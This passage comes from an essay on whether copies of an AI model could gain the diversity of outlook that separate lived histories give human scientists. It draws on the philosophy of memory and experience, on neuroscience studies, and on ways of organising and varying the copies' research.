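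The added spread is more valuable in a search, where one success is enough. Suppose the individual variances now describe the quality of the copies' ideas, and that quality follows a bell curve. The best of 100 ideas will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the typical one. That is 2.5 points for fresh copies, whose standard deviation is 1, and about 10 points after the year apart, when the standard deviation is 4. This gain depends on having a test that can pick out the best idea.

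Once a copy has found an idea worth 10 points, the company will want to share it with the others. If they all adopt it, the typical copy immediately gains 10 points, which further separate work could not guarantee. But the next hundred ideas will be variations on that one, again with a standard deviation of 1, and the copies are unlikely to find a better approach that is very different from it. A company that shares every finding has in effect a single researcher working very fast, though it would waste most of what its copies learn if it never shared anything.

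The best time for copies to pool what they have learned depends on the problem. When a drug is urgently needed and one approach clearly works, sharing everything immediately makes sense. When nobody has a good approach, it is better for copies to work apart for longer. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest something like the way science is organised now, in which groups work separately and put only finished results in a shared database. Copies could share measurements and warnings immediately, since a faulty instrument or a cheat can harm everyone, but keep half-formed ideas and interpretations to themselves until each group has tried its own.

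Before merging its copies, a company can also save each one's notes and any addition to its weights. If the common approach later fails, the company can restart the copies with the outlooks they had before they heard of that approach, whereas scientists who have spent ten years in a field cannot forget what they learned there. The restarted copies would need time to catch up with the evidence, and the company would have to be willing to pay for work on ideas it had already passed over.

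## Is any of this variety impossible without a separate life?

If a copy of an AI model spends a year in a laboratory, a company can duplicate the results of that experience in minutes, since the notes and changed weights are only files. The duplicate would have the same outlook without having been there. A separate life, meaning a long course of experience that other researchers don't share, may therefore be just one way to produce a distinctive researcher. People often mean different things when they say that an AI model "cannot" have what a lived past gives a scientist, and some of the obstacles are much easier to remove than others.

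### Four meanings of "cannot"

| What "cannot be reproduced" may mean | Example | What would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| It is absent from the training data | The Moscow group's notebooks on sapphire | Somebody hands over the notebooks |
| Nobody has recorded it, though somebody could | How Checkhov moved his hands as he hung a crystal | Cameras and sensors |
| It takes living through | Whether a new drug is safe after twenty years of use | About twenty years |
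| It is impossible in principle | Truly remembering a conversation that one never had | Nothing |

Copies would have to live separate lives to differ as people do only if some of those differences were impossible in principle to produce any other way. Such an impossibility can be hard to tell apart from a practical obstacle. Much of what Kolmogorov told his students in the 1930s is lost only because nobody wrote it down, though that would have been easy. A drug trial that follows patients for twenty years can't be shortened with money, but only one group has to run it, and every copy can then read the results the same day.

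### The argument from traces

The case against such an impossibility has three premises:

1. A past affects a researcher's work today only through traces it has left in the researcher and in the surroundings.
2. Those traces could be copied, or produced in some other way.
3. Two researchers with the same traces and the same surroundings would ask, notice and conclude the same things, apart from chance.

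If all three are true, someone could have any difference found between researchers without having lived through the past that usually produces it. Traces of that past include memories, skills and scars, as well as notebooks, instruments and what colleagues remember about the researcher.

Bertrand Russell considered a way the first premise could be false. As Bernecker (2001) explains, philosophers assume that memories leave traces because a cause seems to need an unbroken chain of events leading to its effect. Russell thought the physiological evidence for such traces was inconclusive, so he described "mnemic causation", in which a past experience acts directly on the present across the gap in time. If that happened, a scientist and a perfect physical duplicate might still behave differently. Russell thought this was possible but not likely.

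*Structural brain preservation* cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Long-term memory and personality survive largely intact, so they can't depend on continuous activity. *What are memories made of* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of the connections between its cells. But the respondents did not agree on which physical features matter most, and they gave a median estimate of about 40% for the chance that anyone could extract a long-term memory from a static snapshot of a brain.

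Some direct evidence supports the second premise. A mouse normally learns to avoid a smell if something unpleasant accompanies it. In *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) used light to activate brain cells that normally respond to one particular smell, while also activating pathways for reward or aversion. The mice later sought or avoided that smell, though they had never smelled it before. UT Southwestern's *implanted memories teach birds song* describes a similar experiment in which songbirds used implanted memories to guide their singing without lessons from a parent. Those memories encoded only how long the notes should last.

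However, the mice learned only if the two kinds of stimulation went together during training. The learning depended on a sequence of events in their brains, so it was closer to a fake experience than to a copied memory. Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*. They used light to reactivate cells that had been active when a mouse formed a memory, and the surrounding network responded with its own usual patterns rather than the one they imposed. Nobody can yet write anything like a physicist's feel for sapphire into a brain.

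The second premise is true between copies of an AI model, because engineers can copy every weight and note exactly. Traces can't be copied this way from a person to a model, because the connections in a brain have no counterparts among a model's weights. The argument therefore shows at most that a copy could in principle have the traces a farmer's childhood leaves, and it gives no method for putting them there.

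### A philosopher made by lightning

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed an extreme thought experiment to test whether the past itself matters. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) quotes the story. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" moves into Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write articles about his philosophical interests, and nobody can tell the difference.

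Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and Davidson did not see how it could mean anything by its words or have any thoughts.

Ruth Millikan also denies that Swampman thinks, and adds an evolutionary reason. In her view, a heart or a brain has a proper job because of what natural selection favoured in earlier hearts and brains. Swampman has no ancestors, so nothing settles whether its brain is working correctly. She argues that this is more than a quarrel about words, because only history can determine what a thought is about. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses philosophers with the opposite intuition, that Swampman would have thoughts like anyone else's.

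Both sides of this dispute accept that Swampman would write the same articles as Davidson, so we don't need to settle it to ask whether useful variety requires a lived past. But Davidson stipulated that the articles would be the same, so the story can't prove it, and the support has to come from what scientists know about brains. Read and Allesøe (2019), in *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, also object that the story doesn't account for one of its own details, that Swampman appears suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. This matters because the argument from traces requires the same surroundings as well as the same brain.

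History also matters to science because a memory is evidence of an event only if the event helped to cause it. Suppose lightning produced a replica of Checkhov, the Moscow physicist. The replica would seem to remember measuring a Q of 400 million. But a slightly different bolt could have produced someone who remembered 40 million just as confidently, so neither memory would be evidence about sapphire.

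The same is true of a copy's notes. If a company invented a year of laboratory records and gave them to a copy, the records might change its outlook and lead it to a good question, but they would not be evidence. A duplicate of real records would be evidence, because actual measurements helped produce their contents. So although a new outlook could come from anywhere, a person or instrument has to be there to make a new observation.

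### Mary, Vegemite and templates

Experience may also give people something that no record could contain. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room but knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Jackson concluded that some facts about experience are not physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* calls this "knowledge argument" one of the most discussed arguments against the view that everything is physical. If Jackson was right, a copy could read every physical fact about a scientist's life and still not know what the scientist's experiences were like.

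David Lewis answered him in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) with the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. Lewis agrees that lessons can't teach anyone what Vegemite tastes like, but says that people who taste it gain abilities rather than information. They can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis compares this to a machine that stores facts and makes a template of any pattern somebody shows it. If the machine has a full description of a pattern but no template, it has all the information but lacks an ability.

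Lewis developed this view in *What Experience Teaches* (1988), where he called experience "the best teacher" but did not think it was the only possible one. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, notes that Lewis allowed that future neuroscience, or magic, might put someone into the same physical state as a person who has had the experience. Some philosophers object that knowing how to do something is a way of knowing facts, so Mary would gain information after all. *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* suggests that Lewis could answer this. Even if he couldn't, the objection is about what Mary gains and doesn't show that seeing red is the only way to gain it.

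Lewis's description of a machine fits some of what AI models do. The scientist in Hou and colleagues' interviews who knew chimpanzees by sight probably couldn't have taught a model this skill in words, but could have shown it labelled photographs. Engineers could then have given the resulting weights to every copy, so the copies wouldn't each need to spend time with chimpanzees, though someone had to. A model could sort the photographs correctly whether or not it felt anything on seeing a familiar chimpanzee.

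Words can also convey more than the example of Mary suggests. Yuri Cath discusses the philosopher Nancy Sherman, who has never been to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans. He argues that someone like her can know many truths about how war feels, though not in the way veterans know them from having felt it. *Knowing what it's like* (2023) goes further and treats such knowledge as a matter of degree. On that view, Lewis had some idea of how Vegemite tastes even though he never tried it. A well-read copy might know a fair amount about living with endometriosis. Nobody has shown whether what it would miss is what leads patients to new research questions.

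### Experiences that change what a person wants

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change what people care about as well as what they know. Her example in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) is a person invited to become a vampire. Vampires recommend it, but the person can't know what it is like without becoming one, and by then may have different values. Paul thinks having a child or emigrating can be like this. Someone who chooses by imagining their future life is therefore judging something they can't yet imagine, partly for a future self whose values may differ from their own.

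Paul says the need to have the experience is a physical necessity that comes from the limits of language and the way minds work. This is a weaker claim than saying that learning without the experience is impossible in principle, and it fits with Lewis's exception for neuroscience. It still creates a problem for a company that wants to choose useful pasts for its copies. Living with a sick child might make a researcher care about a question that looks dull to everyone else. Before anyone has had that experience, the company may not see why the question is worth asking, and so may see no reason to provide the experience.

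Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. They imagine a fairground "Mystery Closet" that gives visitors an experience they have almost certainly never had. If thousands of visitors all say it was wonderful, a newcomer has excellent reason to go in. Watching how other people behave and having had similar experiences can also help. Testimony is less helpful when it is mixed. In their simplified example, half the people who try durian, a strong-tasting fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, so a newcomer can only assume an even chance of either reaction.

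Copies would have an advantage over people in predicting the effects of an experience. One copy's report on a year in a children's hospital should be a very good guide to how an identical copy would respond to the same year. The company could also show the resulting ideas to a fresh copy, so that it did not have to rely on the judgement of a copy that the year had changed. But while people know at once whether they enjoyed an experience, an unusual experience may not lead to its one important research question until ten years later, and until then there is nothing to report.

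### Staying a member

A duplicate of a researcher's traces captures one moment, but collective tacit knowledge keeps changing, as Collins found after he drifted away from the physicists. A company could keep up by making a new duplicate every morning, so the argument from traces still holds, but someone would have to remain in the community to be duplicated.

Membership in a group also depends partly on how other people see the member. Davidson's friends welcomed Swampman because they took it for Davidson. If Davidson had survived the lightning, they would have had to decide which of the two to confide in. Similarly, a laboratory that had come to trust one copy might not trust its duplicates. In principle one could duplicate the whole laboratory, including everyone in it, but the two laboratories would start to diverge the same day.

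### Traces that nobody can specify

Duplicating a trace is much easier than describing one. Checkhov could tell when a thread had too much grease on it, but his group could not say how much was right. To build that judgement into a model from a written specification, an engineer would need somebody who already had the judgement and could put it into words. Copying a file doesn't require anyone to understand the judgement, but somebody or something must have acquired it first.

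The physicist Charles Bennett's mathematical idea of logical depth may explain why histories are hard to make from scratch. The blog post *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) defines an object as deep to degree d, with s bits of significance, if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps could be made at least s bits shorter. Any explanation in which the object arose quickly then includes s bits' worth of "ad-hoc assumptions". The result of a very long calculation can be deep. A row of zeros is not deep, because a short program prints it quickly. A random string isn't deep either, because its shortest program is roughly the string itself, which also prints quickly.

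No fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process is very unlikely to. The chance roughly halves with each extra bit of significance, so at 20 bits it is about one in a million. Deep objects can still be copied quickly. A few bacteria in a bottle of broth may fill it by morning, although sterile broth will not turn into bacteria overnight.

If a scientist's outlook is deep in this sense, a company could not invent an equivalent one quickly, but it could duplicate one that a copy had already developed. Nobody has shown that outlooks are deep. The rule is also stated in computing steps rather than years, so a fast enough computer might simulate a career in an afternoon, if the company knew what to simulate.

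### Variety that nobody planned

A designer who decides how copies should differ will choose the differences they think matter. Suppose a company gives a million copies different disciplines, instruments and home countries. If the useful difference turns out to be whether a researcher has looked after animals, the copies may all be the same in that respect. Human lives differ in this and many other ways without anyone having to think of them.

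One answer is for the company to vary the copies' instructions, data and tasks at random, keep the versions that do well, and vary those again, much as evolution does. This can find combinations that no designer would have thought of, but it can be expensive. Twenty features that a copy either has or lacks can combine in 1,048,576 ways. At the $15 a day that each agent cost in Masumori and colleagues' trial, trying each combination for a year would cost about $5.7 billion.

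The bill could be far smaller if each feature helped or harmed independently of the others. The company could then run one ordinary copy and 20 others that each differed from it in one feature, for about $115,000. But features that help only in combination would look useless in such a test. For example, a farm childhood may help a biologist only if they also meet the right teacher.

Random variation also needs a designer, because somebody has to write the list of 20 features and the test used to judge which copies did well. If the test gave no credit for null hypotheses, for example, the copies that evolved would vary greatly but never propose one. Changing every weight at random would avoid the need for a list, but most such changes would probably make the model worse.

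No one plans how people's lives differ, but the differences aren't random. A farm child learns about soil, weather, debt and sick calves together because a farm has all of them, and what the child learns about one helps make sense of the others. A program that picked facts independently would rarely produce such a coherent set. People also live their lives for their own reasons, so science gets this variety with almost no effort.

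The simplest way to give copies variety that is both coherent and unplanned may be to put them in different real places. A company could place one copy in a fishing port and another in a rural clinic, and let each decide what to look into. The company would choose the places, but it would not have to think of everything in them. After a few years, the copies would have had separate lives in the ordinary sense. The company would have done this because it was easier than inventing those lives.

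### Having something to lose

Some people keep working on an idea for years after most of their colleagues have rejected it. Barry Marshall, who with Robin Warren traced peptic ulcers to bacteria, drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984 to show that they could cause disease, and his stomach became inflamed. He risked his health and had a scientific reputation to win or lose. A copy with no health, career or limited lifespan might not be as stubborn.

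The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a desire for credit can help a scientific community divide its work. A simplified example shows how. Twelve scientists can choose between a method with a 60% chance of success and another with a 30% chance, and the chances don't depend on how many people work on each. If they all pick the better method, the community has a 60% chance of success. Now suppose that those who chose a successful method share the credit for it equally. With eight people on the better method and four on the other, each person can expect the same credit:

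0.6 ÷ 8 = 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075

Nobody gains by switching. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is now 1 − (0.4 × 0.7), or 72%.

An assigned goal could do this job well. The company would tell a third of its copies to use the less promising method. Assigning goals might work better than relying on reputation, because reputation also makes scientists timid. A young researcher whose next job depends on senior colleagues has good reason to avoid ideas they find silly.

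Having something at stake can also keep people attached to wrong ideas. Joseph Weber defended his claims to have detected gravitational waves until he died in 2000, long after most physicists had concluded that his detectors could not have picked them up. Marshall was stubborn too, but people remember his stubbornness more fondly because he was right.

Mortality probably encourages persistence too. A scientist who has spent twenty years on one approach, and has perhaps twenty left, can't easily start over in another. But death also lets fields change direction. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published more, drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers. A company could imitate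 this by retiring an influential copy, or by temporarily hiding its notes from newer copies.

It is uncertain whether an instruction to persist would keep a copy going for years. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues followed soon dropped their most ambitious aims. A firmer instruction might have helped, but it could also have made them defend a bad idea. In the immigration experiments by Miao and colleagues, copies assigned a belief became more suspicious of results that went against it, as critics say stubborn scientists do.

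Even a copy that followed such an instruction well would differ from Marshall in that the company would have to decide which unpopular ideas deserved a stubborn copy, and could cancel the project when it lost patience. Human scientists also need money and jobs, but they can seek them from many funders and employers, who don't all have the same blind spots. A copy would have similar independence if it controlled its own budget or could earn a living. The closest any agent came to this in Masumori and colleagues' trial was selling a book for $5, enough to keep the agent running for eight hours.
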